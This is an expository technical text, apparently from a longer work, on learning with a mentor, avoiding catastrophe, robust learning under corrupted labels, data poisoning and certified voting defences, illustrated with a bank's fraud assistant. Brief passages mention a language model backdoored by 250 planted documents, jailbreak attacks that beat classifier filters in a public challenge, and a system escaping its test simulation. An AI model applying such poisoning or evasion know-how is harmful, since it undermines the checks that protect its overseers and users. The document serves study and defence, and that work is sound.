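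For a finite list of rules and a limited number of false answers, there is a simple repair: discard a rule only after r + 1 replies have contradicted it. If at most r replies are false, the right rule never collects enough contradictions for the learner to discard it. The learner still answers only when all surviving rules agree, so its own answers are always correct. Each request produces at least one new contradiction, because the surviving rules disagreed. The N − 1 wrong rules can absorb at most r + 1 contradictions each and the right rule at most r, so

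requests ≤ (r + 1)(N − 1) + r.

For N = 1,024 and r = 5, this comes to 6,143.

| Learner, with 1,024 rules | Most mistakes of its own | Most requests | Effect of one false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | None, but it needs a label for every payment | Can remove the right rule |
| Enumeration | 0 | 1,023 | Can remove the right rule and end all requests |
| Sayedi and colleagues, one mistake allowed | 1 | About 45 | Can remove the right rule |
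| Discarding after six contradictions | 0 | 6,143 | None on later answers, for up to five false answers |

Caution makes the limit rise much more with each false answer the algorithm must tolerate. One more false answer adds 1,024 to the cautious algorithm's limit on requests, but only 2.41 to the weighted majority algorithm's limit on mistakes.

The repair also doesn't protect the transfer that prompted the question. If the mentor wrongly says "approve", the money is gone, and the repair only keeps the assistant from drawing the wrong conclusion about the next transfer.

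It is also generous to assume a fixed number of false answers. If the mentor is wrong 5% of the time, about 307 of the replies to 6,143 requests will be false, far more than five. Raising r does not help, because each increase of 1 allows 1,024 more requests, which will produce about 51 more false replies. In the worst case, the repair works only if the mentor is wrong less than about once in 1,024 replies. The bank could reach that error rate by taking the majority verdict of seven reviewers. If their errors are independent, the panel is wrong about once in 5,000 cases, and the chance of more than five false verdicts in 6,143 requests is roughly one in 700. This could take up to 43,000 individual reviews, and it would not help against a forged document that fools all seven reviewers.

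All of this assumes that the right rule is on the list. If it is not, the surviving rules may agree on a wrong answer, in which case the learner will not ask for the correct one. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this assumption by allowing some error in the learner's best available model.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) measures a learner by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The payoff of each decision is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. If every payoff is 0.9999, that chance falls to about 37% over 10,000 decisions. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can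 observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. For guidance, it can only ask the mentor, who shows what he or she would do with the current input.

The regret is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the learner's. The usual goal in standard theory is sublinear regret, which may grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues aim for subconstant regret, which must approach zero as T grows. Later rounds cannot undo earlier risks, but T is the planned length of the run, so a learner that knows it has a longer run ahead can be more careful from the first round.

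To avoid asking about everything, the learner must be able to carry advice over from one input to another. Plaut and colleagues call the necessary assumption local generalization. Let μₜ(x, a) be the payoff of action a on input x in round t, and m(x) the mentor's action. For any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore one of 3 mm, the same is probably true of one of 3.1 mm with the same density and location.

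Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a mentor who never causes one. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. There are so many sections that the learner never asks about most of them, so it has to guess and is wrong about half the time. The sections can't be too small, though, because local generalization limits how risky the wrong action can be within a narrow section. With L = 1, a million decisions and 1,000 requests, the construction uses about 31,600 sections and leaves the learner with about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

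The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that a hostile environment can force on the best learner when some rule in the class is right. A class of 1,024 rules has a Littlestone dimension of at most 10. The dimension is infinite for rules of the form "block every transfer above a certain amount", because the environment can always choose an amount between the largest one known to be safe and the smallest one known to be unsafe. Such a class can still meet the other sufficient condition, which requires a finite VC dimension and "smooth" inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every combination of answers. Inputs are smooth if no small set of them comes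 up far more often than it would under a uniform distribution.

The algorithm has two parts. The first is similar to weighted majority. It proposes an action, and it asks the mentor and updates its weights only on randomly chosen rounds. The second part compares the current input with earlier inputs that the learner asked about because they were unfamiliar, and for which the mentor recommended the proposed action. If none of these is close enough, the learner asks the mentor and follows the recommendation. The first part keeps the number of mistakes low, and the second keeps each mistake small, because the learner acts without asking only when the input is close to one for which the mentor recommended the same action.

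When a single number describes each input, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T^(1/3), but the risk from each one shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/3). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million decisions then include 100 mistakes with a risk of one in 10,000 each, for a total risk of 1%. The number of requests for help grows as T^(5/6), which gives 100,000 requests, or a tenth of all decisions. With n numbers per input, this exponent becomes (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). For ten numbers, which is few for a bank transfer, the learner would ask for help on roughly 72% of a million decisions. The theorem shows that caution and independence are compatible in principle, but in practice the method would not save much staff time compared with asking every time.

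The mentor's policy must stay the same throughout, belong to the class of policies that the learner knows, and never be hopeless on any input. It need not be optimal, but the learner is only guaranteed to be almost as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, perhaps nobody should build it. Their analysis does not allow for replies that depart from the mentor's policy. A false "approve" would stay on the list of precedents permanently, and the learner would then treat similar transfers as familiar when it should ask about them.

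### Other forms of help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to a learner whose actions affect the situations it meets later, and which must earn a high reward as well as stay safe. The learner never gets a reset, yet its average shortfall against the mentor approaches zero. With ten numbers per input, its requests to the mentor grow as T^(21/22), where T is the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, that means requests on about 53% of a million decisions. The paper calls such bounds "only barely sublinear" and suggests starting with a set of recorded data to reduce them. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is, and obtaining one remains a major open problem.

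In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a learner that has no mentor and can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The learner gets no feedback when it abstains, just as a spam filter gets none on the emails it blocks. They show that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and only where the evidence so far does not show that acting is harmful. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, and the best course is never to act.

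*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that uses pessimism to decide when to defer to a mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that they could fall to −L, a large negative number. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent will never be the first to cause a given event, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event and C is a constant. The agent cannot run on any real computer, because it weighs every computable model of the world, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

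The guarantee also depends on the mentors never causing the event themselves, but a larger L can make up for a few lapses. By the paper's formula, an L about 47 times as large keeps the agent from causing the event even after mentors have caused it five times. The limit on how often the agent has to call a mentor for safety rises in proportion to L, so here too, tolerating mentors' errors means more requests.

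Kosoy's delegative learning, which predates this work, requires less skill from the mentor. The adviser only has to avoid traps and have some minimum probability of choosing the best action, so the agent can end up doing better than its adviser. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser, and acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, the adviser might have taken the same action. The regret bound includes the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5, so with 1,024 hypotheses it provides no guarantee until the planning horizon exceeds about 10^18 steps, ignoring constants. Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also allowed for "corrupt" states, in which both the adviser and the reward become unreliable. Kosoy acknowledges in the post that its requirements are unrealistic for human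 advisers, since they assume someone who can already avoid every catastrophe.

A mentor with consistent faults can still be useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. The paper's learner learns to correct each expert's answers while deciding whose answers are worth requesting. It needs to see the true outcome after every round. But a bank learns the outcome of an irrecoverable transfer only after the money has gone, and it may never learn the outcome of a transfer it blocked.

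Thieves could also exploit a cautious assistant by flooding it with strange transfers until the staff have no time to review them properly. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) and *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) study abstention as a defence against planted inputs. According to the later paper, earlier work achieved few mistakes and few needless abstentions for any class of finite VC dimension, provided the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance. These results do not penalise the learner for abstaining on planted inputs. That is a fair way to judge the learner, but the bank still has to pay staff to review those transfers.

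### Rehearsing catastrophes

Christiano has proposed a model called learning with catastrophes, in which the learner can consult an oracle during training. The oracle reads a transcript of observations and actions and judges whether the transcript is catastrophic. The transcript can be imaginary, so the learner can find out which behavior is catastrophic without harming anyone. In real use there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

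With unlimited calls to the oracle, a simple loop will make any competent learner avoid catastrophes. Before each real episode, the developers run the learner in every possible environment. If a run is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. The loop ends because a competent learner needs only a limited number of examples to find a policy without catastrophes. But the search is impossible in practice, because an episode with just 100 yes-or-no observations has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences to try.

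Adversarial training replaces the search with a second model, which acts as the environment and is rewarded whenever it causes a catastrophe. The learner trains on each of these failures. Once it has avoided catastrophe in a set number of consecutive episodes against the second model, it moves on to a real episode. This protects the learner only if the second model exposes its weaknesses at least as well as real episodes would.

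*Online Learning 2*, a post, describes Jessica Taylor's idea of using a guess about where the danger lies to find rare mistakes with fewer tests. If one payment in a million triggers a fatal mistake, developers who test at random need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If their guess is good enough that one test in a hundred triggers the mistake, they need about 300. The method assumes that the guess gives every dangerous input at least a known fraction of its proper weight, which may be very hard to achieve, according to the post. It also assumes that testing is harmless, which would be false if the system could escape from its simulation.

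One objection is that the model assumes some policy is safe in every environment. This is false if the oracle judges only by results, because an environment could always produce a disaster whatever the learner does. For example, a thief with flawless forged papers would fool any assistant. Either the developers must limit what the environment can do, or the oracle must judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the learner could see. Christiano's version does the second, counting a transcript as catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision on plausible observations. The oracle must then be a better judge than the learner, and further training will not teach the learner to avoid any terrible decision that the oracle wrongly accepts.

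Ziegler and colleagues tested adversarial training in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They used a language model that continues stories and, as an artificial catastrophe, chose any description of someone getting hurt. A classifier filtered the continuations, and contractors searched for injuries that it missed. After adversarial training, contractors could still find such injuries, but the average time to find one rose from 20 to 44 minutes without software assistance and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

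Developers later applied similar filters to real dangers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that in more than 3,000 hours of attacks on a model guarded by such filters, nobody found a single method that unlocked most of the forbidden answers. Participants in a public challenge soon found one. These filters reduce the number of catastrophes that reach the mentor or the customer, but the evidence does not justify relying on one alone when a single failure is unacceptable.

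### The bank's irrecoverable transfers

With 50 irrecoverable transfers a day, the bank can have the assistant ask about all of them, which makes 18,250 requests a year. If two people spend five minutes each on every transfer, the work takes about 3,000 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. The repaired enumeration algorithm could make up to 6,143 requests, about four months' worth of transfers, and would be safe afterwards only if the right rule had been on the list, so the saving is hardly worth the risk. At 5,000 transfers a day, the bank would need an assistant that asks selectively, and should make it ask whenever a transfer is unlike those that staff have already approved.

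Two people should have to approve any irrecoverable transfer, because losing the money is much worse than delaying an honest payment. Suppose one such transfer in 500 would go to a thief, or about 37 a year, and each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. A single reviewer would let nearly two of these through every year. Two reviewers with independent errors would both miss one about once in eleven years, but they would hold up about one honest transfer in ten, each requiring a call to the customer. The reviewers should work from separate evidence, for instance one from the paperwork and the other from a call to a number already on file, since otherwise the same forgery could deceive them both.

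A false "approve" can do further damage if the assistant learns from it. The bank can limit this by waiting, say, 60 days before it adds an approved transfer to the training data, so that victims have time to complain. The delay does little harm here, since the assistant keeps asking in the meantime.

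## Choosing a model of corruption and finding the lowest possible error

The 60-day wait keeps some false approvals out of the training data, but the bank's reviewers still get about five of each day's 100 labels wrong. The harm from these errors depends on how many there are and on what their source can see and change. If the reviewers make mistakes at random, the assistant only needs more labels, but if the thieves have an accomplice with access to the database, the assistant's error rate may stay above a fixed level however many labels the bank collects.

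### What the source can see and change

In the models below, clean examples are independent draws from one distribution of payments, each with the label that the correct rule would give.

Random label noise flips each label independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. It does not alter the payments themselves. This model fits reviewers who occasionally press the wrong key.

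In agnostic noise, an adversary who knows the correct rule chooses a faulty way of labelling payments before the bank draws its sample. The faulty labels can differ from the correct ones on at most a fraction η of payments. An error in the manual that makes reviewers wrongly accept a certain type of invoice has this effect. Nasty classification noise is a stronger version in which the adversary sees the sample before choosing which labels to change, as a bribed supervisor could when going back over the year's reviews.

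Under malicious noise, the adversary controls a random subset of the examples. Each example is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary can choose any payment and any label. Suppose a gang makes 5% of all payments and designs them to mislead the reviewers. About 5% of a random review sample then comes from the gang, but the gang cannot remove other people's payments from the sample.

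Nasty noise, also called bounded or strong contamination, removes that last restriction. The adversary inspects the whole clean sample, chooses a fraction η of the examples, and replaces them with anything. A corrupt database administrator could do this by replacing the most informative records with misleading ones.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, sort models of corruption by whether the adversary sees the clean data and whether it can add examples, remove them, or both. In Huber's model, it can only add examples, and must choose them without seeing the clean data. A guarantee against nasty noise also holds under all the weaker models, so the safe choice is the strongest model the bank cannot rule out. But assuming a stronger model than necessary raises the lowest error the bank can hope for. If the bank keeps a tamper-proof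 copy of every record, it can rule out deletions and plan for malicious noise instead, which nearly halves that error.

### Estimating one number

Estimating an average is the simplest learning task. If 1,000 payments average $50 and somebody enters one as $10 million, the mean rises to about $10,050. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted examples that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean this fraction is zero, because one corrupted example is enough in a sample of any size. For the median it is one half, because the median stays within the range of the clean values as long as they are the majority.

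The breakdown point does not measure how much damage corruption can do below that threshold. If an adversary replaces the lowest 10% of payments with enormous ones, the median moves to the 60th percentile of the clean data, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation too high if the clean data follow a normal distribution.

A larger sample does not reduce this error. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, even in Huber's model, no estimator can get closer to the mean of a normal distribution than order η standard deviations. An adversary can take two normal distributions whose means are that far apart and add different outliers to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No amount of data from the mixture is enough to determine which distribution was the clean one.

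Any such guarantee also needs an assumption about the clean data. If one payment in 1,000 loses 50,000 dollars to fraud and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 50 dollars. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction η = 0.1% of the data can delete every record of a loss, leaving no sign that any occurred. The median doesn't help, because it is zero even on the clean data. If the bank knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, the lowest possible error is of order σ√η. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.32σ at η = 10%, compared with 0.1σ for normally distributed data.

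### Many numbers at once

Now suppose 10,000 numbers describe each payment, and that in clean data they are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Taking the median of each number separately gives an error of order η in each. Across d numbers, these errors can add up to a distance of order η√d, which is 10 when d = 10,000 and η = 10%. The Tukey median, which takes every direction in the data into account at once, reduces the error to order η. But computing it is NP-hard in general, and the exhaustive method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe takes time that grows like 2^d.

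Removing the points that lie furthest from the centre does not work either. A clean point typically lies √d = 100 away from the mean, because small deviations in 10,000 numbers add up. An adversary can place 10% of the points at that distance, all in the same direction. These points shift the mean by 10, and they are not removed because each one is no further out than a typical clean point.

What gives them away is that they share a direction. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 900, and spectral filtering uses this to find them:

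1. Compute the mean of the data and its covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
3. If this variance is close to 1, as it would be in clean data, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along this direction, remove the points with the highest scores, and return to step 1.

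In the example, the shifted mean is 90 away from the corrupted points and 10 away from the centre of the clean ones. The corrupted points therefore score about 8,100 each and the clean ones about 100, so the filter removes the corrupted ones. Stopping at step 3 is also safe, because any corrupted points that remain can shift the mean only slightly. To shift it by s, a fraction η of the points must lie about s/η away on average, which adds about s²/η to the variance. If the variance exceeds 1 by at most 0.1, then at η = 10% the shift is at most about 0.1.

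Efficient methods of this kind date only from 2016. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) showed that the filter needs close to the smallest possible number of examples and works under much weaker assumptions than its inventors made. Using the filter still requires knowing how much variance is normal. If 2% of the bank's customers are builders who make large, irregular payments, they also raise the variance in one direction, and the filter may remove them as if they were corrupt.

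### Random label noise only costs data

With random label noise, the learner can still find the correct rule. A rule that is wrong about a fraction e of payments disagrees with a fraction

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

of the noisy labels. This is smallest when e = 0, so with enough labels the correct rule stands out as the one with the fewest disagreements. The noise shrinks the difference between any two rules by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of labels it takes to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the bank needs roughly

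1/(1 − 2η)²

times as many labels. The factor is 1.2 at the bank's rate of 5%, about 1.6 at 10%, and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information.

This result holds only if every kind of payment has the same error rate. An overall rate of 5% could also mean that reviewers mislabel every payment of one kind, which makes up 5% of the total, and label the rest correctly. More labels would then only make the assistant more certain of its wrong verdict on that kind. The bank should not rely on the formula if it has not measured the error rate for each kind.

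### The lowest error against an adversary

Adversarial noise leaves an error that no amount of data can remove. The table gives the smallest error that a learner can guarantee for every class of rules, apart from a small excess ε that shrinks as the sample grows. A deterministic rule always gives the same answer on the same input, while a randomized rule may choose its answer at random. The deterministic limits have been known for decades. Blanc (2026) completed the randomized limits in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*.

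| Corruption model | Deterministic rule | At η = 10% | Randomized rule | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.6% |
| Agnostic, or nasty classification | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

All these errors are measured against the correct rule. A learner that only has to predict the corrupted labels has an easier task, because under agnostic noise the rule with the fewest disagreements achieves an error of about η.

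The proof that no deterministic rule can beat 2η under nasty noise needs only one "heavy" point, an input that comes up very often. Suppose that 20% of payments are purchases of the same gift card, and the learner cannot tell them apart. Two candidate rules agree about everything else, but one approves the gift card and the other blocks it. A sample of 1,000 payments contains about 200 of these purchases. The adversary flips the labels of about 100 of them, or 10% of the sample (η = 10%). Whichever rule is correct, the learner now sees about 100 approvals and 100 blocks, and a larger sample would show the same even split. A deterministic rule must either approve or block the gift card, so in one of the two cases it will be wrong about every gift card purchase, which is 20% of all payments, or 2η.

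The simplest learner, empirical risk minimisation, matches this limit. It picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, so the chosen rule does too. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain the factor of two in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. The chosen rule's disagreements may all be with clean labels, and it may also be wrong about every example the adversary removed.

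A rule that approves the gift card half the time misclassifies 10% of payments in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, a deterministic choice also has an average error of 10%, so randomizing lowers the worst-case error without improving the average. Blanc points out that a randomized rule is equivalent to a stated probability, which is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer, as in a weather forecast. Instead of tossing a coin, the bank could send any payment whose probability is near one half to a member of staff.

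The same construction works for malicious noise with a less probable point. Suppose gift cards make up 11.1% of clean payments. Of 1,000 examples, 900 are clean, including 100 gift cards, and the adversary makes the remaining 100 examples gift cards with the opposite label. The gift card labels are again evenly split, so a deterministic rule risks an error of 11.1%, while choosing the label by coin toss limits the error to half that.

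Blanc also shows that heavy points are the only reason a deterministic rule does worse. If no single input is common, the learner can toss the coin once for each possible input and keep the result. This adds error of order √(p ln(1/δ)), where p is the frequency of the most common input and δ is the chance that the method fails. With p at one in a million and δ at 1%, that is about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring constants. For instance, if every gift-card purchase had its own reference number, a rule that approved the even numbers would have about the same error as the coin.

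### What a trusted record of the inputs is worth

The increase from 10% to 15% under nasty noise happens because the adversary can hide a whole kind of payment. Suppose gift cards and phone top-ups each make up 10% of real payments, and 800 rare kinds make up 0.1% each. Any combination of labels for these kinds could be correct. The adversary deletes most of the top-ups from the sample and gives the rest false labels, keeping just enough to look like one more rare kind. It replaces the deleted top-ups with falsely labelled gift cards, so gift cards now make up 20% of the sample, split evenly between true and false labels.

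The learner can do no better than guess at random on gift cards, which adds 5 percentage points to its error. It also cannot identify the top-ups among the 801 kinds that look rare and have consistent labels. Its best policy is to accept all of those labels, so it gets every top-up wrong, which adds another 10 points.

A learner that knows the real mix of payments could detect that top-ups had almost vanished from the sample. To learn the mix, it needs only a trustworthy set of unlabelled payments. The bank's existing log of 10,000 payments a day would work, provided that whoever can alter the review records cannot also alter the log. Comparing the sample with the log takes little work, and under nasty noise it reduces the lowest possible error from 15% to 10%.

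For each candidate rule, Blanc's learner for this setting estimates how much corruption the adversary would have needed if that rule were correct, based on the labels that contradict the rule and on payments that are over-represented in the sample. It then searches for predictions whose error against each candidate is no greater than the corruption estimated for that candidate. The estimate for the correct rule is about η at most, so the error against that rule is also at most about η, even though the learner never identifies which rule is correct.

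No single learner is optimal in every row of the table. Suppose only one kind of payment is in doubt, and two thirds of its labels are "approve" and one third are "block". Under malicious noise, if "approve" is correct, the adversary wrote a third of the sample and the error limit is 25%, so the learner must approve at least three quarters of the time. Under agnostic noise, if "block" is correct, the adversary changed two thirds of the labels and the error limit is two thirds, so the learner must approve at most two thirds of the time. No learner can meet both limits. Blanc's malicious-noise learner is a reasonable default for someone unsure which model applies, because it guarantees an error of at most 3η/2 under the other models, better than any deterministic rule can guarantee.

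### The cost in labels and computing time

The number of labels these learners need grows in proportion to the VC dimension d of the class of rules. Blanc's malicious-noise learner needs on the order of d/ε² labels. For d = 10 and an excess error ε of one percentage point, that is 100,000 labels, ignoring constants, or nearly three years of reviews at the bank. If the bank accepts an error of 0.51 η/(1 − η) + ε instead of 0.50 η/(1 − η) + ε, the requirement falls to the order of d/ε. That is 1,000 labels, or ten days of reviews, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

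Computing time was a harder problem for nasty noise. Blanc's learner for a known input distribution has to search through an enormous set of combined rules. Klivans and colleagues replaced the search with an online learner of the kind that has low regret. In each round, it chooses a weighted mixture of the candidate rules and takes their majority vote. A candidate earns a high reward if the vote's error against it is large compared with the corruption that candidate implies. A result of Blanc's keeps the mixture's own reward close to zero. Low regret then means that no single candidate, including the unknown correct one, could have earned much more on average. The votes therefore have an average error of at most about

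η + ε + regret/T

over T rounds, and the last term vanishes as T grows.

The method runs in polynomial time if it has access to an oracle, a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements on any dataset. Finding that rule is NP-hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The method also needs on the order of d/ε⁴ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, that is a billion labels, which the bank's reviews would take 27,000 years to produce.

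Klivans and colleagues also give algorithms that need no oracle, for rules that low-degree polynomials can approximate. These algorithms guarantee an error of η + ε, while earlier efficient ones for such rules guaranteed 2η + ε at best. But for a linear classifier on normally distributed data with n features, the new ones take about n^(1/ε²) steps. With 100 features and ε = 10%, that is 10^200 steps, so the bank could not run them at any useful accuracy.

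According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), any class of rules that can be learned efficiently for all input distributions under malicious noise can also be learned this way under nasty noise at the same rate. But if the distribution is fixed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the rate of malicious noise that efficient learners can tolerate may be arbitrarily many times higher than the rate of nasty noise.

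### When correct examples do harm

An adversary can harm a learner without adding any false labels. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary who looks at the clean sample and then adds any number of correctly labelled examples. The learner receives all the examples in random order and has to do well on the original distribution.

The most striking example of an algorithm that corruption harms is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which is close to optimal on clean data. To classify a new payment, it lists every combination of labels that some rule gives to the sample and the new payment together. From each pair of combinations that differ in just one label, it picks one, making these choices so that the largest number of times any combination is passed over is as small as possible.

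Suppose the bank has 1,000 customers with two cards each. Candidate rule i labels only customer i's two cards as stolen, and the correct rule labels no card as stolen. The clean sample contains 500 payments, all made with first cards. The correct combination, "all honest", has one competing combination for each customer involved, and the algorithm allows it to lose to at most one of them. The new payment is no more likely than any other to be the one where it loses, so the error is at most about one in 500.

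The adversary now adds an honest payment with the second card of every customer in the sample. The rivals for these customers then differ from the correct combination in two labels instead of one, so the algorithm no longer compares them with it. When a payment arrives from an unseen customer, the algorithm compares the correct combination only with that customer's rival. The correct combination can lose this comparison and stay within the limit of one loss. If the algorithm settles such ties at random, it gets half of the unseen customers wrong. Since at least half of all customers are unseen, its error rises to at least 25%.

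Larsen and colleagues found a milder effect on learners that take a majority vote among rules trained on parts of the sample. With n clean examples, a constant number of added examples can raise these learners' error from order d/n to order (d/n) log(n/d). Empirical risk minimisation keeps its guarantee of order (d/n) log(n/d) whatever correctly labelled examples the adversary adds, because the correct rule still fits them all. The one-inclusion algorithm also keeps its guarantee if the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the sample.

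*When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) reports Mehrotra's proof that for some classes of rules no learner can avoid the extra logarithm. Johny shows that a learner is immune if correct additions can only shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong. One such learner blocks a payment only if every rule that fits the labels would block it. More correct labels rule out more candidate rules, so the learner may catch more thieves but never starts to block an honest customer. If at most two accounts belong to thieves, for example, its error is at most 76/n whatever the adversary adds. Mehrotra's bound for a comparable but vulnerable class is log(en)/(30n), where e is about 2.718, and it exceeds 76/n only when n is at least about 10^990. The theorems therefore don't show that the logarithm matters for any actual dataset.

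Developers often make additions of this kind, such as rotated copies of images or duplicate examples of a rare class. The bank would do the same if it looked at its random reviews and then ordered extra ones where the assistant seemed weak. The extra reviews are still worth having, but the bank should mark which labels came from the random sample. A learner that can tell the two groups apart can always ignore the extra reviews, so they cannot leave it worse off.

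### Average error and a single kind of decision

All the limits in the table apply to the average error over all payments, so the adversary may concentrate the whole error on one kind of payment. Irrecoverable transfers are 50 of the bank's 10,000 daily payments, or 0.5%. Among the 36,500 random reviews in a year, about 182 concern such transfers. An adversary could flip 91 of those labels to produce an even split, as with the gift card. The corruption rate would be only 0.25%, and the theorem would correctly limit the error to 0.5%, but a rule that got every irrecoverable transfer wrong and no other payment would still meet that limit.

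Anyone applying these results to a particular kind of decision therefore has to work out η for that kind alone. In this case η is 50%, and no guarantee holds at that rate.

The lowest possible error is higher if the adversary knows which payment it wants the assistant to get wrong and can tailor the corruption to it. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) showed that this error is of order dη if some rule in the class is always right. With d = 10 and η = 1%, this is about 10%, ignoring constants, compared with the 2% that a deterministic rule can guarantee when the adversary has no particular target. If no rule in the class is perfect, deterministic learners cannot guarantee performance close to the best rule's. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proved that randomized learners can, with an excess error of order √(dη), or about 32% in the same example.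 These limits apply to a whole class of rules, and a certificate for one particular prediction can sometimes give a stronger guarantee.

### Large neural networks

The impossibility results apply to neural networks as much as to any other learner, because the gift-card argument assumes only that two rules are possible and that the adversary can make the data identical under both. If a network has already been trained on other relevant data, that training may provide good grounds for favouring one of the two rules, and the network can then do better than the limit. The bank would then be relying on the earlier training data, which may also have been corrupted.

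The positive guarantees mostly do not apply to large networks. They require more examples than the VC dimension d, but these networks can often memorise their training data. If a network can reproduce any set of labels on its n training examples, its VC dimension is at least n by definition. A guarantee that requires d/ε² examples then requires at least n/ε², when only n are available.

Average error is also a poor measure of the attacks that most worry developers of language models. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can have an average error close to zero.

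Spectral filtering is the easiest of these methods to use with a network, because developers can run it on the numbers that the network computes internally for each example. The calculation is the same as for raw data, but the guarantee still depends on the variance of clean examples being below a known limit in every direction. Developers would have to check this on data known to be clean, and check it again after retraining, because retraining changes the internal numbers.

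## Certifying a prediction against changed training examples

A certificate guarantees that the verdict on a single payment will stay the same even if up to a stated number of training examples change. A bound on average error doesn't protect any particular payment, because all the errors it allows could be on transfers that can't be recovered.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes bounds on average error as "distributional" guarantees, which assume that new inputs come from the same source as the clean training data. A certificate doesn't require that assumption, and the bank can compute one without clean data. If the bank's records differ from the clean ones by no more than the certified number of changes, the clean records would have led to the same verdict.

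### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi's method, partition voting, limits how many models a single example can influence:

1. Choose a fixed rule that assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

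The rule that assigns examples to parts must ignore their position in the file. Otherwise an adversary could shift every other payment into a different part, and change all the models, by inserting one payment at the top. Training must also be repeatable, or the votes could change even though the data had not. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples in each part and fixed the starting point of the random number generator.

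Adding or removing one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 90 to block a payment. After 34 changes the vote is still at least 126 to 124, but 35 changes can bring it to 125 all. The rule for ties then decides the outcome. Levine and Feizi give a tie to whichever answer comes first in a fixed list. If the bank lists "block" first, the verdict survives and the certificate is 35. An "approve" verdict with the same 160 votes would lose the tie, so its certificate is 34. For a choice between two verdicts,

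certificate = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the loser, and t is 1 if the loser would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

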